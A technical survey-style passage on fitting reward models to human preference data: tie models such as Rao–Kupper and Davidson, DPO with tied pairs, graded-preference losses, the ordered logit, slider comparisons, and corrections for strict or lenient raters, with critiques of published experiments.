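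Labels that include ties can help tell the two models apart. Under Rao–Kupper, the tie share divided by the product of the two win shares is the same for every pair (8 when ν is 3). Under Davidson, it is the squared tie share divided by that product that is the same for every pair. A developer would have to pool many similar pairs to estimate these ratios, since most pairs have only a few labels.

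The effect of forcing a choice depends on what people do when they would rather call a tie. If they guess, the result is the same as splitting ties at random, and the fitted gap is 0.77. If they follow their faint impression of which response is better, the threshold no longer matters. A then wins with probability σ(1), and Bradley–Terry recovers the true gap of 1. Wang and colleagues hoped for the second behaviour when they left out the tie option.

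A tie option can still make each label more informative. At a true gap of 1, with ν known to be 3, the average curvature of the Rao–Kupper loss is 0.27. For forced choices, the average curvature is 0.20 if people follow faint impressions on pairs they would have called ties, and 0.14 if they guess. One label with a tie option therefore carries about as much information as 1.4 forced choices in the first case and 2 in the second. This advantage would shrink if people stopped looking for differences because they could declare a tie.

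### The bias from forced guesses, and an attempt to correct it

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive a formula for the gap that Bradley–Terry learns when labels follow Rao–Kupper and people who see a tie guess. Let d be the true gap and x = e^d. Over the common denominator (x + ν)(1 + νx), the numerators are

A wins: x + νx²; B wins: x + ν; tie: (ν² − 1)x.

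Giving half the ties to each side and dividing A's total by B's gives the odds that Bradley–Terry fits. Their logarithm is the learned gap:

learned gap = d + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2νe^(−d))].

With ν = 3 and d = 1, the added term is log(9.68/12.21) = −0.23, which gives the 0.77 in the table. The term always shrinks the gap but never reverses the order of two responses. It shrinks the gap by at most log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), which is 0.51 for ν = 3.

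Liu and colleagues state the formula for all pairs, but a reward model can't satisfy it for every pair at once. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the formula gives a gap of 0.77 for each of those pairs and 1.61 for A over C, but the two short gaps add up to only 1.54. If labellers see the three pairs equally often, the best fit is 0.79 for each short gap and 1.58 for the long one, so the formula is still a good approximation here.

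Their correction for datasets without ties adjusts the gap in the wrong direction. At each step, the algorithm takes the model's current gap as the learned gap, solves the formula for d, and puts d into the Bradley–Terry loss. But the labels reflect the shrunken gap, so the loss should shrink the model's gap before comparing it with the labels. In the example, the published algorithm converges to a gap of 0.58, which is further from the true value of 1 than the 0.77 reached without the correction. A loss of −log(P(chosen wins) + ½·P(tie)), with Rao–Kupper probabilities, would recover the true value.

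The algorithm nevertheless did better than DPO in their tests. Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a very small model, on the forced choices in HH-RLHF. Test accuracy was 53.3% with ordinary DPO and 60.4% with the correction at ν = 5. The altered loss is steeper near a gap of zero, which may have helped a weak model learn faster in a single pass through the data. Removing the bias can't explain the gain, because the bias never changes which response has the higher reward. With the larger Pythia-2.8B, the corrected version won 55.8% of decisive comparisons against DPO with Llama 3 as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen2.

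They also tested the full Rao–Kupper loss. Lacking human data with ties, they asked the same two language models whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama answered yes for 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs, and Qwen for 3,553. They then trained on mixtures with different shares of tied pairs. The Rao–Kupper version's advantage over DPO grew with the share of ties and was largest when every pair was a tie.

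That last comparison provides little evidence about the quality of the learned reward. DPO starts with every implied reward gap at zero, where the tie loss is already at its minimum. Training the Rao–Kupper version on only tied pairs therefore leaves the model unchanged, so the comparison is between the starting model and one that DPO has trained on nearly arbitrary winners. It is evidence that such training does damage. In a different setting, *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization* (2020) similarly reports that a search algorithm guided by comparisons did worse when ties were broken randomly than when they were modeled.

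### DPO with tied pairs

Chen and colleagues ran the more informative experiments. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The best and worst formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they trained a model with DPO on human preferences, then, for each prompt, treated the pair with the smallest gap in implied reward as a tie. They still labeled one response in each tied pair as the winner when training with ordinary DPO, but labeled the pair a tie when training with the Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions.

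The table gives each method's best result and the lowest KL divergence from the starting model at which it reached that result. It leaves out one DPO run in which the model scored 67.7 by writing translations three times too long.

| Training | Chinese–English score | Divergence | Summary win rate | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29 | 71.5% | 57 |
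| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18 | 69.5% | 71 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 12 | 68.0% | 12 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13 | 71.5% | 54 |

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse. With a tie model, performance held up and the policy generally stayed closer to the starting model. Chen and colleagues use the formula for the best policy to explain why it moved less. If people split evenly on a pair, the ideal difference in reward is zero, so the policy should keep the starting model's ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, which limits how far tied pairs let it move.

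A larger β also keeps the policy close to its starting point, and the Chinese–English results don't rule out that it would work just as well. The runs on clear pairs went no lower than a divergence of 29, where scores had not yet fallen. The summarization runs are better evidence because they include low divergences. Near a divergence of 6, DPO on clear pairs won 59.0% of comparisons with human-written summaries, and the Rao–Kupper version won 65.6%. Each figure comes from 256 comparisons and has a standard error of about three points, but the Rao–Kupper version also did better at neighbouring settings. On a smaller French–English dataset, the best scores of all four methods were within 0.2 points of each other.

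Ties also made the implied rewards less confident. On new tied translations, DPO trained on clear pairs alone gave reward gaps with a standard deviation of 13.2 at β = 0.1, so it strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations. With the Rao–Kupper version, the standard deviation was 1.3.

Guo and colleagues trained with the same Rao–Kupper loss and report better results than DPO even on data without ties. On such data the loss is −log σ(gap − log ν), so each win needs a larger gap to reach the same loss. With ν = 3, a 73% majority produces a gap of 1.72, instead of 0.99 under DPO's loss. Because the data contain no ties, any benefit comes from changing the target or the course of training.

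### No difference, or no agreement

Researchers have used the word "tie" for different things. In the published version of their paper, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add experiments in which their methods beat DPO on translation and mathematics. Chen's conference slides define a tie in mathematics as two equally correct solutions to a problem that the model solved in all eight attempts. In the added translation test, a tie is a pair of translations that different quality measures ranked in different orders.

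Tang and colleagues question whether ties on Arena mean that two chatbots are equally good. They tested four systems for rating chatbots and found that ignoring ties improved predictions of later results, including ties, by a relative 0.5% to 3.0%. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the questions GPT-4.1 judged easiest, and hardly depended on how close the chatbots' ratings were. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a stronger link between ties and how evenly matched chatbots were on Arena. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of chatbots, but 21.1% across pairs that were nearly even in decisive votes.

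Tang and colleagues may be right about chatbots, but reward models score single responses. If a strong and a weak chatbot both correctly name the capital of France, a draw is good evidence that the two answers deserve the same reward. The finding is still a reason not to use one tie parameter for every prompt, since people may call ties more readily on some kinds of question.

A single tie parameter also fails when people disagree. Indifference and an even split between two opposed camps look the same in anonymous forced choices, but not when labellers can choose a tie. Suppose nobody sees a difference between A and B, while half the labellers strongly prefer C to D and the other half strongly prefer D to C. With ν = 3 and gaps of 4 in opposite directions for the two camps, 50% of the answers comparing A and B are ties, but under 5% of those comparing C and D are.

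A Rao–Kupper reward model with one reward per response and one ν can't reproduce this. When trained on equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, it sets both reward gaps to zero and ν to about 1.75, so it predicts 27% ties for each pair. The developer could let ν vary with the prompt and the responses, which would at least show where people split evenly but rarely call a tie. The difference between the pairs matters because the chatbot can give anyone either A or B, but if it gives everyone C or everyone D, half the users will strongly prefer the other response.

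## Fitting graded preferences such as "slightly better"

In *Llama 2* (2023), people chose between two chatbot responses and then marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Developers who use such grades usually adapt the Bradley–Terry loss in one of three ways. Let d be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one.

| Loss | Formula | Typical settings, strongest grade first |
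|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled | −w·log σ(d) | w = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p·log σ(d) − (1 − p)·log σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

The margin loss comes from the Llama 2 team, and Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss with HelpSteer2-Preference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the soft-label version to work on Apple's language models.

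When everyone calls one response "slightly better", the margin and scaled losses keep falling as the reward gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes them, just as with a unanimous forced choice. The soft-label loss with p = 0.75 is lowest at a gap of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10.

### A margin inside the loss

The expression σ(d − m) is the probability of a win in the Rao–Kupper model, with m in place of log ν. That model also assigns a probability to ties. The margin loss has no term for ties, and the data contain none, so training can lower the loss by widening the gap d, which reduces the probability of a tie.

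Suppose labellers follow Rao–Kupper with ν = 3 and a true gap of 1, and the developer discards the ties. Plain Bradley–Terry then estimates the gap as 1.47. The margin loss with m = log 3 estimates it as 2.35, even though m is set from the correct ν.

Larger margins widen the score gap for small majorities even more. If 60% of people call A significantly better and 40% call B significantly better, a margin of 3 produces a gap of 2.32, compared with 0.41 under plain Bradley–Terry. This may help explain why training with a margin split the Llama 2 reward models' scores on test responses into two clusters, and why a larger margin strengthened the split. The Llama 2 paper warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

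They tested two sets of margins on held-out comparisons of helpfulness. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

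The gains are small, and they measure only how well the reward model orders the responses. Meta later dropped the margin because it helped less as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Some developers calculate a margin instead of asking people for grades. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that margins alone did little for the pairs with the strongest estimated preferences, whose gaps were already large. On these pairs, the training loss fell quickly while the validation loss rose. Soft labels slowed the fall in training loss, and combining them with margins worked particularly well. This fits the formulas, since only the soft labels stop the gap from growing without limit. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) bases the margin on how much more probability the model assigns to the chosen response than to the rejected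 one. This margin measures the model's confidence, not how strongly anyone preferred the response.

### A weight outside the loss, and soft labels

For the scaled loss, let W(A) be the total weight of the labels for A and W(B) the total for B. The loss for the pair is −W(A)·log σ(gap) − W(B)·log σ(−gap), which is lowest at

gap = log(W(A)/W(B)).

Wang and colleagues describe the weight as equivalent to showing the model strongly graded pairs more often. But the weight depends on the answer, so for the same pair, a person who says "much better" counts more than one who says "slightly better". A weight that depended only on the pair would just change the distribution of comparisons.

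The soft-label loss is linear in p, so the best reward gap depends only on the average of p. If each p is the probability that A is preferred, the best gap is the log-odds of that average.

These differences can change which response gets the higher reward. Suppose 60% of people call A slightly better and 40% call B much better. Plain Bradley–Terry puts A's reward 0.41 above B's, and adding margins of 1 for "slightly" and 2 for "much" widens the gap to 0.52. The scaled loss, with weights of 1 and 2, gives A a total weight of 0.6 and B a total of 0.8, so B leads by 0.29. Soft labels of 0.75 for "slightly" and 1 for "much" average 0.45 for A, so B leads by 0.20. The scaled and soft-label losses let a strong minority preference outweigh a weak majority one, which moves the reward from the Borda score towards the mean.

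### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of the three losses comes with an account of how people choose a grade, and that developers have to set the numbers by hand. They propose the ordered logit, a standard model for ordered answers. The labeller's impression of the difference is the reward gap plus logistic noise. Thresholds divide the possible impressions into intervals, and she reports the grade whose interval contains hers. The probability of a grade is

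P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap).

Suppose there are five answers, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the gap is 1. The impression exceeds 1.5 with probability σ(1 − 1.5), or 37.8%, and exceeds 0.5 with probability σ(1 − 0.5), or 62.2%. The difference, 24.5%, is the share who say "slightly better".

| Much better | Slightly better | About equal | Slightly worse | Much worse |
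|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.8% | 24.5% | 19.5% | 10.7% | 7.6% |

With three answers and thresholds at −log ν and log ν, this is the Rao–Kupper model.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the reported grade. Its slope with respect to the gap is 1 − σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap), which is zero midway between the two thresholds. For "slightly better", this midpoint is 1, so training raises a gap below 1 and lowers a gap above 1. The margin and scaled losses never lower the gap of a correctly ranked pair. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so training on that label always raises the gap.

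The next table shows the gap each loss would fit to a single pair if people's answers followed this ordered logit. It uses margins and weights of 2 and 1, and soft labels of 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Only the soft-label loss includes the "about equal" answers.

| True gap | Plain Bradley–Terry | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 2.57 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 4.11 | 2.62 | 1.61 |
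| 3 | 3.45 | 5.34 | 3.77 | 2.52 |

A gap three times as large as another becomes 2.1 times as large with the margin loss and 3.2 times as large with soft labels. Adjusting β in the KL penalty can't correct these ratios. The ordered logit would recover all three gaps, but only because the answers were generated from that model.

Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which adds up a logistic loss at each threshold for whether the grade lies above it. Under the ordered logit, the true gap and thresholds minimise each of these losses separately, so with unlimited data the all-threshold loss has the same target as fitting the ordered logit directly. This holds even though they present the loss as free of assumptions about probabilities. The published formula mistakenly puts "slightly better" in the same interval as "equal". Counting each positive grade as above its own threshold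 corrects this.

### Symmetry and the need for a penalty

If swapping the two responses only reverses the labels, the thresholds must be symmetric around zero. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and test models with and without the restriction. Any asymmetry has to come from the order in which people see the responses. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that people might be more reluctant to endorse a response strongly than to criticise one strongly, but calling A much better than B does both at once. HelpSteer2-Preference has a small imbalance between the two positions, with labellers preferring the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that labellers favoured what they read last, or that stronger language models wrote more of the second responses.

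When the thresholds are learned and every training pair already falls in the correct interval, doubling all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. Bradley–Terry has the same problem when a network can fit every label. If many people graded each pair and disagreed, their disagreement would determine the scale.

Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Without the penalty, thresholds and rewards grew throughout training. With λ = 1, both settled early, and with λ = 0.1, the thresholds moved in sudden jumps before settling. The team excluded model versions saved during the jumps.

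The penalty also sets the scale of the reward, because smaller thresholds require smaller reward gaps. The published algorithm adds the penalty to the loss for every batch, so its influence doesn't fade as the dataset grows. The fitted gaps are therefore not pure maximum-likelihood estimates, and a developer who changes λ will probably need to choose β again.

### How the ordered logit performed

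Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which measures sensitivity to subtle differences and resistance to style bias. Each cell gives the average percent accuracy on RewardBench, then on RM-Bench.

| Data and model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordered logit, symmetric | Ordered logit, asymmetric | All-threshold |
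|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 / 65.7 | 75.7 / 62.1 | 72.2 / 58.8 | 84.3 / 65.1 | 80.9 / 61.6 | 82.0 / 65.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 / 60.7 | 80.0 / 63.0 | 69.4 / 53.5 | 77.9 / 64.7 | 76.7 / 58.0 | 78.3 / 60.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 / 62.5 | 78.1 / 60.5 | 80.7 / 62.7 | 76.8 / 63.7 | 77.7 / 57.3 | 79.2 / 61.4 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.1 / 67.3 | 80.5 / 67.1 | 80.7 / 67.6 | 76.5 / 66.6 | 76.4 / 64.8 |
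| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 / 62.0 | 75.6 / 58.4 | 69.9 / 58.3 | 74.9 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 60.8 | 68.7 / 56.5 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 / 60.9 | 73.0 / 60.7 | 70.0 / 58.7 | 76.4 / 61.5 | 68.5 / 56.3 | 67.4 / 55.3 |

The symmetric ordered logit scores best in seven of the twelve comparisons, and one of the three simpler losses scores best in four. On RewardBench, the scaled loss scores best twice with Mistral, and soft labels score best once with Zephyr. On RM-Bench, the margin loss scores best once, also with Mistral. Averaged over the six rows, the symmetric model scores higher than the best simpler loss by just under 2 points on RewardBench and by 1 point on RM-Bench.

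These leads are hard to distinguish from chance, because the team trained with a single random seed. Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. When they moved the grades of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pairs one step up or down at random, RewardBench accuracy was 84.3%, 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and 84.6%, respectively. The scores show no trend and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A one-step move never turns a preference for A into a preference for B, which helps explain why the noise did so little. Replacing grades with completely random ones did more harm, reducing accuracy to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and to 75.7% with half.

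When plain Bradley–Terry ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the rejected response scored an average of 3.83 higher than the chosen one, compared with 0.50 for the symmetric ordered logit. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that their model makes its mistakes with low confidence.

Reward scale could explain nearly all of this fall. The penalty keeps the ordered logit's rewards small, while nothing comparable limits the Bradley–Terry rewards. Dividing every Bradley–Terry reward by 7.6 would also reduce the average mistake to 0.50, without changing how the model ranks any pair. The largest mistakes, about 20 and 2.5, were roughly five times the average for both models, as expected if only the scale changed. Comparing the mistakes with the average gap on correctly ranked pairs would show whether scale is the explanation. Scale can't explain why the number of mistakes fell from 433 to 282.

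The ordered logit can also predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact grade, out of seven, for 29.7% of pairs and was within one level for 72.5%. Afsharrad and colleagues also took models trained on the simpler losses and added thresholds after training. The best of these reached 16.1% and 48.7%.

The three rivals are a weak comparison for the ordered logit because all of them did worse than always answering "equal". That constant answer should score about 22% exact and 55% within one level, since 22% of pairs in the full dataset have a grade of zero and another 33% are one step away. The team fitted the rivals' thresholds on the same pairs that had trained the reward models, where gaps tend to be too large. Fitting them on fresh pairs would have been fairer. The ordered logit still clearly beats the constant answer, reaching about 55% exact and 85%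 within one level on HelpSteer3 validation data.

The grades in this test are rounded averages of several people's answers. For example, answers of 1, 1 and 3 become a 2, which none of the three people chose. The ordered logit's noise here describes how these averages vary, so its thresholds don't show where an individual draws the line between "slightly better" and "better".

### When finer grades carry more information

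Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give a theoretical argument for soft labels. They assign each grade a number between 0 and 1 and assume that, for every pair, the average number equals the share of the population that prefers A. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd.

Under this assumption, graded labels and forced choices have the same average loss for every reward model, and so the same best-fitting reward, but graded labels are less noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A forced choice is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.16. If a tie is also allowed and scored as 0.5, labels of 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the rest have the same average of 0.8 but a variance of 0.06. If the options are 0.25 apart, labels of 0.75 in 80% of cases and 1 in the rest also average 0.8, with a variance of 0.01. By the sandwich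 formula, each label of this last kind would be as informative as 16 forced choices.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. Finer labels never increase this complexity, so they never worsen the bound based on it for the difference between training and test loss.

The saving depends on how well labellers know other people's preferences. To give the labels in the last example, each labeller must know the population's split to within a quarter. Liu and colleagues suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, which changes the task from reporting their own preference to predicting other people's.

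The assumption also conflicts with the ordered logit. In the example with a gap of 1, 73% of people would pick A if they had to choose based on their impressions, but the average soft label is 0.685. Assigning different numbers to the grades could correct this at one gap, but no set of numbers works at every gap unless all the thresholds are zero.

Liu and colleagues used a large reward model to simulate labels that satisfied the assumption, then trained two small language models on them, five times for each kind of label. For the smaller model, RewardBench accuracy rose from 76.7% with forced choices to 80.2% with three grades, 81.0% with five, and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. Accuracy on pairs like those in training hardly changed. The experiment shows that soft labels help when the crowd is unbiased, but it didn't test whether real labellers are unbiased.

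Liu and colleagues consider the Rao–Kupper model unnecessary for reward modelling, because nobody needs to predict ties and each additional grade would add a parameter to tune. The ordered logit avoids this tuning by learning the thresholds during training. Even if nobody uses the predicted tie rates, the way a loss handles ties can change the reward, as the table of fitted gaps shows.

### Sliders and other continuous comparisons

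A slider lets people express strength without choosing a word. On Tournesol, a public site for recommending videos, contributors compare two videos by moving a slider from 0 to 100, as Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, describe. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, provide a family of losses for such data. Let r be the answer, rescaled to run from −1 (strongly for B) to 1 (strongly for A). The developer first specifies f(r), the distribution of answers when two options are equally good. The model is then

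P(r) proportional to f(r)·e^(r·gap).

If r can only be −1 or 1, this is Bradley–Terry with a unit twice as large, so a gap of 1 here equals a Bradley–Terry gap of 2. Adding 0 as a third answer gives Davidson's model of ties. If every slider position is equally likely for equal options, the loss for one answer is

log(sinh(gap)/gap) − r·gap.

For one pair, the best-fitting gap is the one where the predicted average answer, coth(gap) − 1/gap, equals the observed average. An observed average of 0.1 gives a gap of 0.30, 0.5 gives 1.80, and 0.9 gives 10.0. The gap is infinite only when the observed average is at an end of the slider.

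Fageot and colleagues also give each score a normal prior with variance s², which penalises large scores. They prove that a stronger answer in favour of an option always raises its score. They also prove that if answers lie between −1 and 1, adding, removing or changing one comparison moves the list of scores by a distance of at most 4√2·s². The bound holds because each answer adds a limited slope to the loss, while the prior's curvature is constant. If answers are unbounded, a single extreme one can move the scores by any amount.

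The bound is loose. With s² = 1 it is 5.7, even though scores have a standard deviation of only 1 under the prior. It also applies to each comparison separately, so someone who submits a thousand comparisons can have a thousand times the effect. The proof assumes that every option has its own score and that the loss is convex. A neural network reward model shares parameters between responses and its loss is non-convex, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to it.

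### People who use the grades differently

Hoang and colleagues chose comparisons over separate ratings partly because they worried that contributors would use the same rating to mean different things. Comparing two options corrects for a contributor who rates everything low, but not for one who spreads her answers more widely than others, whether she uses a slider or words.

In the earlier example, 60% of people called A slightly better and 40% called B much better. B's supporters may care more, or they may just use stronger words. The scaled and soft-label losses rank B first in either case, and the ordered logit with thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5 also puts B ahead, by 0.22. Keeping only the direction of each answer prevents stronger wording from affecting the ranking, but discards any real difference in strength.

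Labellers who apply the same grades differently can also distort comparisons between topics. Suppose most labellers have thresholds at ±0.5 and ±1.5, but those who judge code say "much better" only above 3. For two programs with a true gap of 1, a model that uses the majority's thresholds will fit a gap of 0.61. Training would then treat differences in code quality as about 40% smaller than equal differences elsewhere. The noise experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues doesn't test for this distortion, although they present it as covering people who consistently overstate or understate their preferences. The experiment moved each altered grade up or down at random, so the errors tended to cancel, whereas one person's habits push all her grades in the same direction.

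A developer who knows who gave each label can fit separate thresholds for each person or group, with a penalty that keeps the thresholds close to the average when data are scarce. This can identify someone who says "much better" even about pairs where she often contradicts herself. It can't show whether she cares more than others, because the thresholds and gaps are both relative to the noise in her own answers.

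## Fitting ratings of single responses by regression

If people rate each response separately, the developer can train the reward model to predict the rating. The usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (r(response) − rating)².

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their reward model has one output for each attribute, and training minimises the squared error over all five. To get a single reward, they added 0.65 times helpfulness, 0.8 times correctness and 0.45 times coherence. They chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so those two outputs are nearly redundant.

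About 1,000 people rated responses. At least three rated each response, and two more were added if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Agreement on helpfulness was initially 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept the three closest ratings, and to 0.791 after the team dropped responses that raters still disagreed on. The team discarded about half of all ratings, so the model learned the average rating of people who mostly agreed.

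### When the average rating is the average reward

With unlimited data, minimizing squared error recovers the average rating of each response. These averages match the mean reward, up to a shift and a change of scale, if each person's rating is a + b·(her reward) with the same a and b for everyone. If only a varies between people, the averages still rank the responses by mean reward as long as raters are assigned to responses at random. If b varies, people who spread their ratings widely have more influence. Suppose one rater gives A a 4 and B a 0, while another gives A a 1 and B a 3. A's average rating is 1 point higher than B's, even if the two raters feel equally strongly.

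Each step of the scale must also be worth the same amount of reward. Suppose that going from 2 to 3 means correcting a wrong fact, worth 5 units of reward, and going from 3 to 4 means better wording, worth 1. Every rater gives response A a 3, while half give response B a 2 and half give it a 4. Both responses have an average rating of 3, but A's mean reward is 2 units higher.

A bounded rating scale also limits how strong a preference anyone can express. In the earlier example, 80% of people favour A by 1 unit and 20% favour B by 10. If one rating point is worth one unit, the minority can express a difference of at most 4 units, so A and B receive the same average rating. Regression's result therefore falls between that of the mean reward, which favours B, and that of Bradley–Terry, which favours A.

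### Strict and lenient raters

Differences in strictness can reverse a ranking when different people rate different responses. Suppose response A deserves a 3 and response B deserves a 2. If a strict rater takes one point off A and a lenient rater adds one to B, A gets a 2 and B gets a 3.

| Response | Deserved rating | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | did not see it |
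| B | 2 | did not see it | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Ordinary regression gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 3, so the worse response wins. The developer can fix this by adding an offset for each rater to the prediction:

loss = (r(response) + offset(rater) − rating)².

If the offsets must sum to zero, the best fit gives the strict rater an offset of −1 and the lenient rater an offset of +1, and the rewards come out correctly as 3, 2 and 2. After training, the developer discards the offsets and keeps r.

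Another fix is to use only the differences between ratings by the same person. The strict rater scores A one point above C, and the lenient rater scores B the same as C, so A should be one point above B. Training on (r(first) − r(second) − difference in ratings)² removes each rater's offset without estimating it.

Both repairs depend on C, which both people rated. Without it, the developer can't tell whether the first rater is strict or saw a worse response. If responses are assigned to raters at random, the developer can also estimate strictness from a person's average rating. Helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a standard deviation of 1.27, so one person's average over 100 ratings has a standard error of about 0.13. But if strict raters handle most of the medical questions, their strictness looks like lower quality in medical answers.

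In HelpSteer2, each rater scored both responses to a prompt, one after the other. A rater's strictness therefore cancels out of the difference between the two scores, as long as data cleaning keeps or drops both scores together. It doesn't cancel out of differences between scores for different prompts.

Researchers in educational testing use a more detailed correction, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries:

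log(P(rating c + 1)/P(rating c)) = quality − rater's severity − attribute's difficulty − threshold(c).

If one rater's severity is 1 higher than another's, her odds of giving any rating instead of the one below it are lower by a factor of e, about 2.7. The thresholds come from the data, so the steps between ratings needn't be equal. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses this model to separate the quality of AI output from raters' habits, including centrality, a tendency to stay near the middle of the scale.

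Giving each rater a fixed severity may not be enough. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that severity can drift over time and needs monitoring, and *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that existing models assume severity doesn't depend on the order in which a person rates things. Slow drift has little effect on the difference between two ratings made in a row, but ratings from the first and last weeks of a project may not be comparable.

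People can also differ in how they use the scale, not just in how strict they are. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine a reviewer whose 0.2 means the same as another reviewer's 0.1, but whose 0.3 means the same as the other's 0.9, so no single offset can correct the difference. They also quote John Langford, who helped run a machine-learning conference in 2012 and found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful".

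They prove that scores are more informative than rankings, even if nothing is known about how people use the scale except that better items get higher scores. Suppose the strict and lenient raters each get one of A and B at random. If the lenient rater gets A, the ratings are 4 and 1, and A correctly leads by 3. If the strict rater gets A, the ratings are 2 and 3, and B wrongly leads by 1. Always choosing the higher-rated response is right half the time, no better than guessing. But the correct lead is larger, so a rule can beat guessing by choosing the higher-rated response more often when the lead is large. One rule from their family chooses it with probability 87.5% for a lead of 3 and 75% for a lead of 1, which makes the rule right 56% of the time.

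The same fact helps regression. A leads by 1 on average over the two assignments. In general, if people agree about quality and responses are assigned to raters at random, the average of their scales still rises with quality, so the average ratings put the responses in the right order, though the sizes of the gaps can be wrong.

### What a coarse scale loses

A rating of 3 shows only that the rater's impression fell between two thresholds. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) measures how much information is lost using Fisher information, the average curvature of the training loss for one label. Suppose impressions have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the thresholds are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For a response whose average impression is 0, a five-point rating carries 91% as much information as the impression, compared with 64% for a like-or-dislike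 answer with its threshold at 0. For a response whose average impression is 3, the five-point rating carries only 27%, because almost everyone gives it the top rating. Coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 have this problem because they average 3.64 out of 4.

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies an extreme case in which all users agree on the order of n items, but each rates items only as a like or a dislike, using a personal threshold that nobody else knows. A user's ratings distinguish two items only if her threshold lies between them. Ranking nearly all the items correctly requires on the order of n² users, while sorting them by pairwise comparison requires on the order of n·log n comparisons. For 1,000 items, that is roughly a million users versus ten thousand comparisons, ignoring constants.

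Differences in strictness are useful in this setting, because if everyone had the same threshold, the ratings would only divide the items into two groups. If thresholds are spread evenly, the share of people who like an item equals its score, so regression would also recover the sizes of the gaps between scores. The result is less discouraging for reward models than it looks, because they pool ratings of similar responses instead of estimating each response's score from its own ratings alone.

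In HelpSteer2-Preference, people consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the ratings lost those preferences. In the other direction, 7.4% of pairs showed no overall preference although their ratings differed by at least a point. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) defines feedback consistency as the agreement between the choice implied by two ratings and a direct comparison. A developer can measure this on a small sample before deciding which kind of feedback to collect.

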